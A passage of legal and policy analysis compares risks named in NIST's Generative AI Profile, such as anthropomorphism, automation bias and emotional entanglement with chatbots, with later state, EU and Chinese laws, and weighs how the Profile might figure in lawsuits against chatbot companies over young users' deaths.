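| "Inappropriately anthropomorphizing" | Notices that a chatbot is not human | A notice does not address the belief that a chatbot has feelings |
| "Automation bias" and "over-reliance" | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Covers only high-risk systems |
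| "Algorithmic aversion" | No close equivalent | Companies already have a financial reason to reduce it |
| "Emotional entanglement" | Oregon's and Washington's rules on relationships with chatbots | These rules protect minors |
| "Entanglement" when retiring a system | Advance notice in China's draft | Does not mention attachment |

Similar wording is weak evidence that NIST influenced these laws. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes the word "anthropomorphic", but researchers used the word long before NIST did. The definition also uses it to identify which products the law covers, while NIST treats anthropomorphism as a risk. The EU published its text on automation bias two weeks before the final Profile. None of the definitions, disclosure rules and crisis protocols that Gluck compares across the three West Coast states refers to NIST. The deaths of young users, which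 Newsom alluded to when he signed SB 243, were a more obvious influence on legislators.

The one clear case of the Profile directly influencing law is the Texas AI statute, which gives a defence to companies that follow the Profile. The defence could matter in a case about a chatbot, because the statute prohibits deploying AI with the aim of inciting self-harm. But companies rarely intend the harm that comes to users who grow attached to a chatbot, and the prohibition would not reach most of the conduct alleged in the suits against OpenAI. Colorado's 2024 law, as enacted, gave similar weight to the AI RMF, but it addressed discrimination.

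A plaintiff could also cite the Profile in court as evidence that a company should have foreseen emotional harm by July 2024, when NIST published the final version. That would not have helped Garcia much, because her son died five months earlier. The Raines' son died nine months after publication, so their lawyers could argue that OpenAI had a public warning. OpenAI could reply that NIST wrote only that there "may also be concerns" and did not name any specific injury.
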